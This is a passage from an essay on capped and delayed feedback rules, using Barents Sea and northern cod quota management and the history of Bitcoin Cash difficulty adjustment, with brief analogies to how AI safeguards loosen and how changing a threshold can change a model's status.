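| 5 | 56.2 | 11.2 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 52.6 | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| 7 | 51.3 | 10.3 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 52.2 | 10.4 | 17.2 |
| 9 | 55.0 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 59.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| 11 | 65.5 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| 12 | 72.4 | 14.5 | 14.4 |

In the first year the quota should fall by half, but the cap allows a cut of only a tenth. The fleet takes 16,000 tonnes more than advised, so the stock shrinks, and the advised catch shrinks with it. The stock stops shrinking only in year 7, when the quota drops below the 20,000 tonnes that the stock gains each year. Even then the quota is nearly twice the advised catch, so it has to keep falling for four more years while the stock grows. By year 11 the fleet is catching 13,100 tonnes from a stock that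 could have supplied 20,000 every year.

The stock can also swing above its target as it recovers. If it grew by much more than 10 percent a year, the cap would hold the quota below the advised catch. The quota would still be under 20,000 tonnes when the stock got back to 100,000, so the stock would keep growing. The fleet would lose catch, although the extra fish would be some insurance against a bad year.

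While the cap applies, each step is a fixed percentage regardless of the size of the error, so the gain is lowest when the deviation is largest. The quota becomes a running total of these steps, and the stock is a running total of growth minus catch. A loop with two accumulations can oscillate without any delay, which probably explains the oscillation that remained in the flatfish study when the assessment was removed.

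A great deal depends on how tight the cap is. The table below uses the same starting point, and its last row uses the averaging rule that Iceland's marine research institute (MFRI) applies to cod.

| Rule | Quota in year 1 | Lowest stock |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 100 |
| 20 percent cap | 32 | 82 |
| 10 percent cap | 36 | 51 |
| Average of last quota and advised catch | 30 | 85 |

Averaging closes half of the gap between the quota and the advice each year, so it makes its largest cut when the gap is widest. A cap spreads the correction over equal percentage steps. In this example, averaging leaves more fish than either cap, but its first cut is 25 percent. Kell and colleagues mentioned an Icelandic-type rule as an alternative but did not simulate it.

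### Cutting faster than raising

Kell and colleagues advise changing catches faster when a stock is low or declining than when it is large or growing. They reason that a cap that limits an increase makes the fleet forgo some catch but leaves those fish in the sea, while a cap that limits a cut may let a depleted stock collapse, and the fishery would then lose all its future income. For depleted stocks they suggest asymmetric caps that allow larger cuts than increases, but say these would need separate testing before anyone recommended them.

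Unlimited cuts disrupt fishing at a bad time, because the largest ones come when catches are already poor. Some cuts will also be mistakes. Suppose cuts are unlimited but increases can't exceed 10 percent, and one faulty survey makes a healthy stock look 30 percent smaller than it is. The quota drops by 30 percent and takes four years to recover. Random errors would therefore push the average quota down even if the stock never changed. Kell and colleagues point out that fishers may comply better with rules that take their needs into account, and better compliance gives scientists more reliable catch data. Steadier quotas may therefore have a benefit that the researchers' simulations left out.

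More recently, Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2025) also found that limiting change can increase the risk to depleted stocks. In *Testing strategies for incorporating new information in fisheries management*, they compared four harvest control rules for two kinds of fish with different life histories. They deliberately gave the simulated assessment wrong values, so that the estimated overfishing limit was 25 percent too high or too low. The rule that limited changes in the permitted catch to 15 percent was the most cautious, because it raised catches only gradually. The rule that limited changes in the fishing rate gave the most stable catch limits but increased the risk for depleted stocks. All four rules kept catches stable when the stock started at 48 percent of its unfished size, so the choice between them mattered mainly for stocks that were already low.

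By analogy, an AI company could let a safeguard tighten at once but loosen only in small steps. That would limit the harm from a real rise in misuse, but a burst of false reports could leave users with needless refusals for several review periods. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of limit on a deployed safeguard, although some methods for training language models clip each update.

### Barents Sea cod from 2020 to 2027

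Norway and Russia jointly manage Barents Sea cod under a rule that caps the yearly change in the quota at 20 percent. Russian scientists have worked outside ICES since 2022, so the annual advice now comes from JRN-AFWG, a working group of the two countries. JRN-AFWG's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2025* (2024) gives the rule as the countries amended it in 2016. The quota is the average catch forecast for the next three years at the target fishing rate. That rate is still 0.40, with the trigger point at 460,000 tonnes, but it rises to as much as 0.60 when the spawning stock exceeds 920,000 tonnes. The cap applies only if the spawning stock is above 460,000 tonnes in the previous year, the present year and all three forecast years. This resembles the advice to cut faster at low stock, but the switch depends on the stock's level rather than its direction.

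The figures up to 2025 come from JRN-AFWG's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2026* (2025). The 2026 quota comes from the Norwegian Government's *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026*. The 2027 advice comes from JRN-AFWG (2026), and the 2027 quota comes from Sedova's *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год* (2026). Weights are in thousands of tonnes.

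| Year | Advised catch | Quota | Change in quota | Spawning stock | Fishing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 690 | 738 | +2% | 893 | 0.49 |
| 2021 | 886 | 886 | +20% | 759 | 0.58 |
| 2022 | 708 | 708 | −20% | 636 | 0.62 |
| 2023 | 567 | 567 | −20% | 657 | 0.63 |
| 2024 | 453 | 453 | −20% | 490 | 0.63 |
| 2025 | 312 | 340 | −25% | 330 | – |
| 2026 | 269 | 285 | −16% | – | – |
| 2027 | 313 | 325 | +14% | – | – |

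The quota rose by 20 percent in 2021, the most the cap allowed, although the stock had been shrinking since 2013. JRN-AFWG later found that assessments had overestimated the stock, particularly before scientists revised the model in 2021. The cap presumably kept the mistaken increase from being larger, but it then slowed the reversal. The quota fell by the maximum 20 percent in each of the next three years, which nearly halved it, but the estimated fishing rate did not fall and was still more than 50 percent above the target of 0.40.

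The people running the system could see this happening. In 2022 the trade outlet FiskerForum quoted Bjarte Bogstad, of Norway's Institute of Marine Research, as saying that the 20 percent rule was limiting the recommended cuts and that he expected a further decline.

JRN-AFWG's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2024* shows the cap's effect in one year. The formula alone gave a quota of 355,655 tonnes, 37 percent below the previous one, and the cap raised this to 453,427 tonnes. The forecast spawning stock for 2025 was about 507,000 tonnes under the capped quota, roughly 80,000 tonnes less than the 586,000 forecast with fishing at the target rate.

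The boats took almost exactly the 2024 quota, but the next year's assessment put the 2025 spawning stock at only 330,000 tonnes, far below both forecasts. It was about 176,000 tonnes below the forecast for the capped quota, an error more than twice the expected effect of one year of the cap, 80,000 tonnes. The cap had also kept the 2022 and 2023 quotas higher, so its total effect was larger than that, though nobody seems to have calculated it.

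Most of the decline came before the first capped cut took effect. The spawning stock fell 65 percent, from 2.19 million tonnes in 2013 to 759,000 in 2021. *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2025* (Howell, Aune and colleagues, 2025) reports that no strong generation of cod had hatched since 2005, despite a large spawning stock and warm water. About 186 million three-year-old cod joined the stock in 2022, compared with 850 million in 2014. Poor breeding is the most likely main cause of the decline, and the cap made it worse by keeping fishing pressure high while the stock shrank.

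The governments' own decisions had less effect in the years when the cap applied. They set quotas 7 to 11 percent above the advice in several years between 2016 and 2020, but followed it exactly from 2021 to 2024. In 2025 they exceeded it by 28,000 tonnes, less than a third of the 98,000 tonnes that the cap added to the 2024 quota.

JRN-AFWG suspended the cap in June 2024, when it forecast a spawning stock of 450,572 tonnes for 2025, just under the threshold. It lowered its recommended quota by 31 percent and wrote that keeping the cap would no longer be precautionary. The countries cut the quota by 25 percent, to 340,000 tonnes. The formula without a cap would have set a similar quota a year earlier, so the cap did more to delay the cut than to reduce it.

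A rule that lifts its change limit in an emergency needs timely evidence of the emergency. Here the suspension came late because it depended on the same forecasts as the quota. In 2023 the scientists expected the spawning stock to stay above 460,000 tonnes in 2025. If they had forecast the 330,000 tonnes they later estimated, the limit would have been lifted a year sooner.

The three-year average made the cuts smaller even with the cap suspended. It added about 55,000 tonnes to the advice for 2026 and about 40,000 tonnes to the advice for 2027, because the scientists expected the stock to grow. Both additions rely on forecasts of young fish, and JRN-AFWG said in 2024 that these forecasts had recently been too high.

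The 2027 quota is the first increase in six years, according to Norway's fisheries minister, quoted in *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027* (Bye, 2026). The record so far covers one long decline and the start of a possible recovery, so it is too short to show the slow cycles found in the simulations. But the two countries have extended the management rules, and JRN-AFWG expects the spawning stock to settle a little above 460,000 tonnes if they follow its advice. The cap could then apply again, just as the very small generations of cod that JRN-AFWG forecasts begin to reach the fishery.

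## Northern cod and the difficulty of reversing a collapse

In the Barents Sea, the quota cuts came late, but the stock survived and may be starting to recover. Off Newfoundland and Labrador, cuts came too late to prevent the collapse of the stock known as northern cod. It shrank by over 90 percent in the early 1990s, and Canada closed the commercial fishery for 32 years.

Stopping most of the fishing did not bring the cod back, which is an example of hysteresis. The rules also depended on history, because Canada closed the fishery under one set of conditions and reopened it under another.

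### From record catches to a moratorium

Catches of northern cod peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The stock then shrank until the late 1970s and partly recovered in the 1980s. By the usual account, scientists overestimated the stock during that decade and ministers delayed cutting the quota. The quota was still 266,000 tonnes in 1988 (Forward, *In cod we trust*, 2026), about a third of the average spawning stock of the 1980s, which the fisheries department later estimated at roughly 790,000 tonnes.

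Canada imposed the moratorium in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. At first the government ordered it for two years, according to FISHBIO's *Canada’s reopened cod fishery on shaky ground* (2025). But the spawning stock kept shrinking until 1995. A fishers' union later told a House of Commons committee that the spawning stock had once been below 10,000 tonnes.

The moratorium never stopped all fishing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) lists a small inshore fishery from 1998 to 2002, another from 2006 onwards (the "stewardship fishery"), and recreational fishing. Reported catches were 4,436 tonnes in 2015 and about 13,000 tonnes in 2023.

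### What waiting costs

Shertzer and Prager (2007), in *Delay in fishery management*, simulated a range of fisheries in which managers waited different lengths of time before reducing the catch of a depleted stock. They point out that such delays are often political. Stricter limits cost money immediately, so managers may dwell on the uncertainty of the science or hope for a good breeding year.

In the simulations, longer delays meant managers had to make larger cuts, and keep them for more years, to restore the spawning stock to the level that supports the largest sustainable catch. Prompt action led to faster recovery and a larger total catch over time.

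An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a stock of B thousand tonnes grows by 0.4 · B · (1 − B/1,000) a year before fishing. It grows fastest at 500, where it can sustain a catch of 100 a year. The stock starts at 400, and the fleet takes 130 a year until managers cut the catch to 50.

| Years of waiting | Stock when the cut comes | Years until the stock is back above 500 |
|---|---|---|
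| 0 | 400 | 3 |
| 2 | 329 | 4 |
| 4 | 239 | 8 |
| 5 | 182 | 12 |
| 6 | 111 | never |

After six years of waiting, the stock's natural growth is only about 40 a year, which is less than the reduced catch, so the stock keeps shrinking. The same cut would have been more than enough at the start.

Shertzer and Prager's simulated stocks collapsed most often under two conditions. The first was *depensation*, in which each fish adds less to population growth when fish are scarce, for example because they have trouble finding mates. In the second, the fleet caught young fish, and the share of the stock caught by a given amount of fishing changed with the number of fish, but the assessment did not account for this change. For instance, if the remaining fish crowd together, boats can keep catching them easily, and the stock looks larger than it is.

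### Why the cod did not come back

The known catches seem too small to explain the weak recovery, although continued fishing would be the simplest explanation. The department estimates that fishing has killed less than 5 percent of cod aged five and over each year since 2004. It estimates that natural mortality since 1995 has averaged a rate equivalent to 37 percent a year.

The split between fishing deaths and natural deaths is uncertain, because the model can count unreported catches as natural deaths. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) cites an analysis that attributes much of the supposed natural mortality to unreported landings, and says the department's own model can't rule this out. Anglers don't have to report their catch. *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues,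 2025) uses returned tags to estimate that recreational catches were about 30 percent of the reported catch from 1997 to 2018. Even with that much added, the recent fishing death rate would be far below the natural death rate. Unreported catches may matter more for the crash itself, when the estimated natural death rate rose above 90 percent a year.

There is little sign of depensation. The number of young fish per spawner did not clearly fall even when the stock was smallest, and a model that allowed for depensation did not clearly fit the data better. Regular (2025) concludes in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* that the stock has probably never been small enough for depensation to show. Regular also considers whether heavy fishing changed the cod genetically by favoring fish that mature early. A genome study found no such lasting change, which suggests the earlier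 maturity is reversible.

Many people blame harp seals. The department added seals to its model in two ways, and both sets of results suggested that seals might be an important cause of death among young cod. But the estimated effect rose and fell with the climate, and the data on what seals eat were uncertain, so the department left seals out. In separate models of the whole stock, seals were not a major influence on its total weight.

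The best-supported explanation is a shortage of food. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and in 2024 was still at about 10 percent of its earlier level. When the department used capelin numbers to predict natural mortality, the largest predicted spike came in 1992, and later rises also followed declines in capelin. But capelin explained only part of the variation, and the early 1990s were also exceptionally cold, so the effects of food and cold are hard to separate. The food explanation also fits recent years. The cod's spawning stock grew, and capelin numbers in 2024 and 2025 were among the highest since the collapse.

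If food is the main reason, northern cod isn't a pure case of hysteresis, because both conditions in the sea and the amount of fishing changed. Either way, a manager who expected a fishing ban to undo the collapse would have been disappointed.

### Canada's three zones

Since 2009, Canadian policy has divided the possible sizes of a fish stock into three zones. The provisional version of the policy defines them relative to B_MSY, the spawning stock that goes with the largest sustainable catch, and F_MSY, the fishing rate that produces that catch:

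- *Critical zone:* below 40 percent of B_MSY. Fishing must be as low as possible.
- *Cautious zone:* from 40 to 80 percent of B_MSY. The fishing rate falls as the stock shrinks.
- *Healthy zone:* above 80 percent of B_MSY. The fishing rate may be as high as F_MSY.

In the cautious zone, the provisional harvest control rule is

F = F_MSY × (B − 0.4 · B_MSY) / (0.4 · B_MSY)

This rule has a high gain. At 60 percent of B_MSY, the fishing rate is half of F_MSY. If the estimate of the stock then drops by 10 percent, the rate drops by 30 percent and the catch by about 37 percent. That is nearly twice the cut in catch that the Barents Sea cod rule makes below its trigger point.

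Shelton (2017), in *Initial tests of the robustness of the provisional harvest control rule*, simulated this rule for three invented fish populations that grew at different speeds. Each started at 20 percent of B_MSY, in the middle of the critical zone. Shelton ran 1,000 simulations of 50 years for each combination of random errors, which affected breeding success, the stock estimate or both.

| Population | Years to reach the healthy zone without fishing | Years under the rule |
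|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 19 | 34 |
| Intermediate | 5 | 10 |
| Fast-growing | 3 | 3 |

These times are for runs without errors. With errors, the populations still reached the healthy zone in at least 78 percent of runs, but they often didn't stay there. The chance of being back in the cautious zone in any later year was as high as 30 percent, while the policy required it to be below 10 percent. Errors in the stock estimate also pushed fishing above F_MSY in the cautious zone, in up to about 70 percent of years for the fast-growing population. Shelton suggested lowering the fishing rate in the healthy zone, or starting to reduce fishing when the stock falls to B_MSY rather than to 80 percent of it.

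Shelton called the simulations a best case. They assumed that managers knew B_MSY exactly and left out the usual two-year lag between data and catch advice. They also assumed almost no fishing in the critical zone, although another researcher had estimated a much higher fishing rate for northern cod in that zone. The results therefore show the effect of measurement errors under a steep rule, but not the effect of delay.

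Canada has no harvest control rule of this kind for northern cod. The department has defined the zones but not a maximum fishing rate or a target for the stock. The zones influence the quota, but the minister may set it at his or her discretion.

### Changing the limit changed the status

From 2010 to 2023, the boundary of the critical zone for northern cod was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period with moderately good numbers of young fish. In October 2023, a scientific review extended the assessment model back to 1954 and replaced this limit with 40 percent of B_MSY. The new model's estimate of the 2021 stock was slightly lower than the old model's, but the stock moved from the critical zone to the cautious zone because the new limit was lower.

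Each limit in the table below is the estimated spawning stock divided by its published ratio to the limit. The 2025 ratio is from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), and the 2025 stock estimate is from an interview with Regular published by Sustainable Fisheries UW. Weights are in thousands of tonnes.

| Assessment | Spawning stock | Ratio to limit | Implied limit | Status |
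|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 411 | 0.52 | 790 | critical |
| 2021 stock, revised in 2023 | 368 | 1.16 | 317 | cautious |
| 2024 | 342 | 1.24 | 276 | cautious |
| 2025 | 524 | 2.0 | 262 | above critical |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | 238 | healthy |

The department wrote in 2024 that the old limit was roughly 40 percent higher than the new one, but its published ratios imply that the old limit was more than twice as high.

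The healthy zone now begins at about 475,000 tonnes, far below the 790,000 tonnes that marked the top of the critical zone until 2023. The campaign group Oceana Canada points out in *Moving the Benchmark Won’t Rebuild Northern Cod* (2026) that the stock would still be critical under the old limit. Even under the limit implied by the 2024 assessment, the healthy zone would start at about 550,000 tonnes, just above the 2026 stock estimate.

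The limit keeps falling because it is tied to B_MSY, which depends on conditions such as natural mortality. When more cod die of natural causes, the estimate of B_MSY falls, and so does the limit. Higher natural mortality can therefore make a stock of the same size look healthier. The department warned of this in 2024, and in 2026 it acknowledged that the stock's status had tended to improve more than its biomass.

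Regular had recommended keeping a limit based on the number of young fish. Under three assumptions about natural mortality, the proposed new limit varied by about 260,000 tonnes, while a limit set where the stock produces half its maximum number of young varied by only 48,000 tonnes. The reviewers preferred B_MSY because it also accounts for fish survival and growth after hatching, and because national policy recommends it.

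*Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management* (Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez, 2024) calculates that a rule meant to withstand scientific uncertainty should stop fishing at about half of B_MSY, rather than 40 percent. For northern cod in 2026, that would be roughly 300,000 tonnes, and the stock would still be well above the limit. The paper's model has only two age groups, and its proposed change is much smaller than the one Canada made in 2023.

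A designer who builds hysteresis into a rule usually makes the condition for loosening stricter than the condition for tightening. Canada had no formal limit for the cod stock when it closed the fishery in 1992, since the zone policy only came in 2009. The stock later qualified for reopening after the limit was lowered. Similarly, a company that revises a threshold in an AI safety rule could change a model's status without any change in the model.

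### Was the reopening premature?

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in June 2024 and has raised the quota twice since. The stock estimates below are from the department's 2026 assessment. Catches are by calendar year, while the 2024 to 2026 quotas apply to fishing seasons that begin in July.

| Year | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) | Commercial limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
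| 2022 | 284,000 | 12,475 | 12,999 |
| 2023 | 291,000 | 13,083 | 12,999 |
| 2024 | 338,000 | 15,705 | 18,000 |
| 2025 | 449,000 | 28,245 | 38,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | – | 59,000 |

Department officials had advised against the reopening and recommended keeping the stewardship fishery at 13,000 tonnes, as Dean-Simmons (2024) reports in *Canada's fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal*. Political advisers in the minister's office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory", according to National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*. The fishers' union went to court over the decision.

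The government argued that the stock had been in the cautious zone since 2016 and that Canada allows commercial fishing of other bottom-dwelling stocks in that zone (Government of Canada, 2024). This argument depended on the revised limit, because the stock had been officially in the critical zone until the revision.

The department's 2024 projections put the chance that the stock would decline by 2027 at 62 percent with no fishing and 71 percent if total catches doubled to 27,000 tonnes. Between the same two scenarios, the chance of being in the critical zone rose from 42 to 52 percent. Critics could argue that a stock likely to shrink even without fishing had no fish to spare, while supporters could argue that fishing made only a modest difference.

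The stock then grew instead, and the scientists revised their estimates for the years before the reopening. In 2024 they thought the spawning stock had fallen from 462,000 tonnes in 2022 to 342,000 in 2024. By 2026 they estimated it had risen from 284,000 to 338,000 over the same period. A rule that responded to the trend would have tightened in 2024 because of a decline that later estimates replaced with an increase. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, had complained in *2J3KL Cod Assessment Highlights DFO’s Failure to Predict Stock Status* (2025) that the department kept predicting declines that fishers weren't seeing.

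The debate is now about how fast the quota should rise. The increase to 59,000 tonnes keeps the total harvest rate at 12 percent, according to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026). Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University, told Forward that boats were taking only 5 to 7 percent of the stock, compared with a common standard of about 20 percent. Eddy's figure probably refers to recent catches, since the 2025 catch was about 6 percent of the spawning stock.

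The conservation group Oceans North (2026) accepts that the stock is in the healthy zone, but wanted total catches to stay at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer. It also objects that nobody fully monitors recreational catches. Total catches could exceed 65,000 tonnes with foreign and recreational fishing included, according to a statement published by ILR Today. The department projected a 44 percent chance of decline by 2029 and a 5 percent chance of falling into the critical zone at about that level, compared with 36 percent and 3 percent at the level Oceans North preferred.

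The growth since 2024 is evidence against the fear that a quota of 18,000 tonnes would soon do serious damage. It doesn't show that the decision was sound when the minister made it, because nobody had forecast the improvement. It's also too early to judge the larger quotas. Most cod in the catch are six to eleven years old, so any effect of heavier fishing on the number of young fish will barely show in catches before the 2030s. If capelin decline again before then, the quota may have to come down quickly.

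## When the governed react to the delay: Bitcoin Cash and a simulated regulator

Unlike cod, which respond to fishing but not to the rule that sets the quota, people who live under a rule can work out how it lags and time their behavior accordingly. In 2017 the miners of Bitcoin Cash, then a new cryptocurrency, did this on a large scale, and researchers could measure the resulting swings because the currency's records are public. A 2026 simulation examines a similar problem, in which a regulator punishes people based on what they were doing some time ago.

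### What mining difficulty does

Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper. Anyone can add a batch of transactions, or *block*, to the public record and collect newly issued coins for it, but must first win a kind of lottery. *Miners* enter by running computers that try one number after another until one gives a result below a certain threshold. A higher *difficulty* means a lower threshold, so each block takes more attempts on average. The *hash rate* is the total number of attempts all miners make per second.

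The system aims at one block every ten minutes. When more miners join, blocks come faster, so the difficulty has to rise. The difficulty is therefore the constraint, the time between blocks is the monitoring signal, and ten minutes is the target. Bitcoin's software waits until miners have produced 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, and then sets

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks / time the 2,016 blocks took)

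It never changes the difficulty by more than a factor of four at once.

This formula would be correct if the hash rate stayed the same. But as Noda, Okumura and Hashimoto (2020), in *An Economic Analysis of Difficulty Adjustment Algorithms in Proof-of-Work Blockchain Systems*, point out, a higher difficulty lowers the reward for each attempt. Some miners then switch off their machines, and the correction goes too far. How far depends on the *elasticity* of the hash rate, the percentage by which it changes when the reward per attempt changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is e and the difficulty is off by a small percentage u, the next deviation is

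u(next) = −e · u(now)

With an elasticity of 0.5, a difficulty that is 10 percent too high becomes 5 percent too low, then 2.5 percent too high, and the swings die out. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same starting difficulty becomes 15 percent too low, then 22.5 percent too high, and the swings grow. Economists see the same pattern when farmers plant according to last year's price.

The rule also counts its waiting time in blocks rather than days, so the delay gets longer when miners leave. At one block every two hours, 2,016 blocks take 168 days.

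### The emergency rule of August 2017

Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in August 2017, after a dispute about how to process more transactions. The same machines can mine either currency, so the developers could not know how many miners would follow them. They kept Bitcoin's rule for adjusting difficulty, but Bitcoin ABC's *UAHF Technical Specification* (2017) added an emergency rule. Whenever the latest six blocks had taken 12 hours or more, the difficulty fell by 20 percent. If blocks came too fast, only the ordinary adjustment, made every 2,016 blocks, could raise the difficulty.

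Six blocks in 12 hours is one every two hours, twelve times the target interval. If the hash rate had stayed the same, the emergency cuts would have stopped as soon as blocks came slightly faster than one every two hours. But each cut made Bitcoin Cash more profitable to mine. Once mining it paid better than mining Bitcoin, miners moved over in large numbers and could produce easy blocks until the next ordinary adjustment. When the difficulty rose, they went back to Bitcoin, blocks slowed down, and the emergency cuts began again.

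Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash*, traced these movements in the records of both currencies and of two large mining pools, whose members share their rewards. They found the following:

- In the easy periods of late September and early October 2017, miners produced 2,016 Bitcoin Cash blocks in three days instead of fourteen.
- In the hard periods, a single block sometimes took about four hours.
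- From 2 to 4 October, only five miners were working on Bitcoin Cash, and two accounts produced about 70 percent of the blocks.
- At such times, someone with 1 to 2 percent of the two currencies' combined computing power could have spent the same coins twice.

The swings were also self-reinforcing, because they gave loyal miners a reason to start switching. A miner who stayed with Bitcoin Cash throughout had to produce the hard blocks, while one who switched took only the easy ones. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the share of the combined computing power that switched back and forth rose from almost nothing to about 40 percent early on. It later fell and rose several times, and exceeded 50 percent in November.

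Some miners may have gone further and triggered the emergency cuts on purpose. Bitcoin Magazine reported at the time that miners seemed either to be acting against their own short-term interest or to be coordinating to trigger a cut. This inference was based on the pattern of blocks, which doesn't show who was involved or what they had agreed.

Developers noticed the problem within weeks. In *Difficulty adjustment*, part of a mailing-list exchange on 25 August, Zander (2017) agreed with another participant that the emergency rule had been important for getting the currency started, but that "the lack of a counter balance" was causing serious problems. The opposite asymmetry, which Kell and colleagues suggested for depleted fish stocks, doesn't reward people for waiting until the rule becomes lenient.

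### A faster rule with a daily swing

Bitcoin Cash replaced both parts of the rule on 13 November 2017. Bitcoin ABC (2017) explained that the emergency rule had allowed the currency to survive but had caused "wild fluctuations of hashrate". Two outside teams tested three candidate replacements, all of which kept the average block time at about ten minutes. One team found that another candidate performed about 3 percent better than the one chosen in most cases, but warned that a large miner could use it to create fluctuations.

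The new rule sets the difficulty afresh for every block:

difficulty = ten minutes × (work in the last 144 blocks / time they took)

The work is the sum of the blocks' difficulties, and 144 blocks should take one day. According to Bitcoin Cash Node's *November 13th Bitcoin Cash Hardfork Technical Details* (2017), the formula treats any time below half a day as half a day and any time above two days as two days. The difficulty therefore stays between half and twice its average over those blocks.

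This ended the worst of the swings. Kwon and colleagues found that the hash rate soon became steadier and that the two currencies came close to a stable coexistence. The new rule may not be the only cause, because the price of Bitcoin Cash had also jumped in the week before the change, which would have kept more miners there anyway. Some miners in one of the pools were still switching in December. The faster rule made switching by hand a nuisance, but Kwon and colleagues noted that a program of about 50 lines could do it automatically.

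Better evidence for the new rule comes from a cut in Bitcoin's mining reward whose approximate date everyone knew in advance. On 11 May 2020 the reward for a Bitcoin block fell by half, as the currency's design required, so many miners had a reason to move to Bitcoin Cash. Kawaguchi and Noda (2021), in *Algorithmic Competition and Coordination Failure between Cryptocurrencies*, used about three months of data from around that time to estimate how miners responded to rewards, and found an elasticity of 0.63 for Bitcoin and 5.39 for Bitcoin Cash. Bitcoin's blocks slowed down and its old rule was slow to bring them back to normal, while the 144-block rule adjusted quickly.

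They then simulated the same weeks with Bitcoin's rule in place of the 144-block rule. After the reward fell, Bitcoin Cash was too easy to mine, so many miners switched to it. The next adjustment made it much too hard, so they left, and the simulated currency stopped working because the remaining miners could not produce the 2,016 blocks needed for another adjustment. The result depends on estimates from one short period, but it suggests that Bitcoin's slow rule works well enough mainly because most of its miners don't switch currencies.

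The 144-block rule had its own fault, which daily averages hid. Ilie, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Unstable Throughput*, counted the blocks mined in each hour. The average over a day was close to one every ten minutes, as intended, but some hours had many blocks and others none. Busy hours tended to come 24 hours apart. Bitcoin's blocks showed no such pattern.

The researchers attribute this to the moving average, which gives every block in its window the same weight. Suppose miners produce a burst of fast blocks one morning. About a day later, those blocks drop out of the calculation. The remaining blocks took longer on average, so the difficulty falls even though the hash rate hasn't changed. Miners who watch for this drop then produce another burst, which leaves the window a day later.

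Noda and colleagues concluded that the 144-block rule was stable. The condition Kawaguchi and Noda cite is an elasticity below 144, and the estimated elasticity is only 5.39. But stability only means that swings eventually die out. For small deviations, the rule makes each new deviation equal to −5.39 times the average of the last 144. This produces a cycle of about 28 hours, with each swing only about 30 percent smaller than the one before. Because blocks arrive at random, new swings keep starting before the old ones have faded. If miners respond more sharply, the swings take longer to die out and the cycle shortens toward 24 hours.

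The cycle lasts about twice the data's average age of 12 hours, whereas in the shower model it lasts four times the delay. Miners respond to the current difficulty almost at once, so no deviation builds up between one block and the next. A search for swings caused by delay should therefore include cycles twice as long as the delay as well as those four times as long.

Individual gaps between blocks could still be very long. On 30 January 2020, CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin Cash network takes more than 5 hours to produce a single block* reported a wait of almost five and a half hours. If there had been enough miners to produce a block every ten minutes on average, the chance of such a wait after any given block would have been about one in 200 trillion, so most of the hash rate must have gone elsewhere.

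### The repair of November 2020

The developers conceded the problem. freetrader, Toomim and colleagues (2020), in *2020-NOV-15 ASERT Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm (aserti3-2d)*, wrote that the daily swing came directly from the moving average, and that it rewarded miners who switched at the expense of those who stayed. Their new rule, ASERT, has no window. It compares the number of blocks since the changeover with a schedule of one every ten minutes:

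difficulty = starting difficulty × 2^(L / two days)

Here L is how far block production is ahead of schedule, and it is negative if production is behind. The difficulty doubles for every two days ahead and halves for every two days behind. A block found instantly raises the difficulty by about 0.24 percent, and a gap of five and a half hours between blocks lowers it by about 7 percent.

L is the running total of every block's deviation from ten minutes, so this is integral control. The control doesn't oscillate by itself here, because the miners' hash rate depends only on current rewards and doesn't accumulate over time. Old blocks never drop out of the total, so a burst on one day doesn't cause another the next day.

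Miners' reactions make Bitcoin's rule overshoot, but under ASERT they speed up the correction. If the difficulty is too high, miners leave and block production falls behind schedule faster, so the difficulty drops sooner. With the elasticity estimated for 2020, each block removes about 1.5 percent of the remaining deviation, so half of it is gone after 45 blocks, or about seven and a half hours. On average, the difficulty doesn't overshoot its proper level.

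| Rule | When the difficulty changes | Signal | Elasticity at which swings stop dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's rule | every 2,016 blocks | time those blocks took | 1 |
| 144-block rule | every block | work and time over the last 144 blocks | 144 |
| ASERT | every block | time ahead of or behind schedule | 575 |

The limits are from Kawaguchi and Noda's *Miners' Reward elasticity and Stability of Competing Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*. The abstract of the later journal version describes ASERT as stable at any elasticity. Either way, ASERT is stable at elasticities far above any that researchers have estimated. But the 144-block rule was also well within its limit, so how a rule treats old data matters too.

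Ilie and colleagues tested the 144-block rule against a formula nearly identical to ASERT's over 100,000 simulated blocks. The switching miners had up to eight times as much computing power as the loyal ones. The average block time barely differed, at 604 seconds under the 144-block rule and 600 seconds under the alternative, but the 24-hour pattern appeared only under the 144-block rule.

The simulated alternative also reacted faster than ASERT, the rule that Bitcoin Cash adopted. Ilie and colleagues suggested a time constant of about 12 hours, while ASERT's is nearly three days. freetrader and colleagues chose the slower setting to balance quick reactions against random variation in block times. The repair therefore involved more than making the rule respond more strongly.

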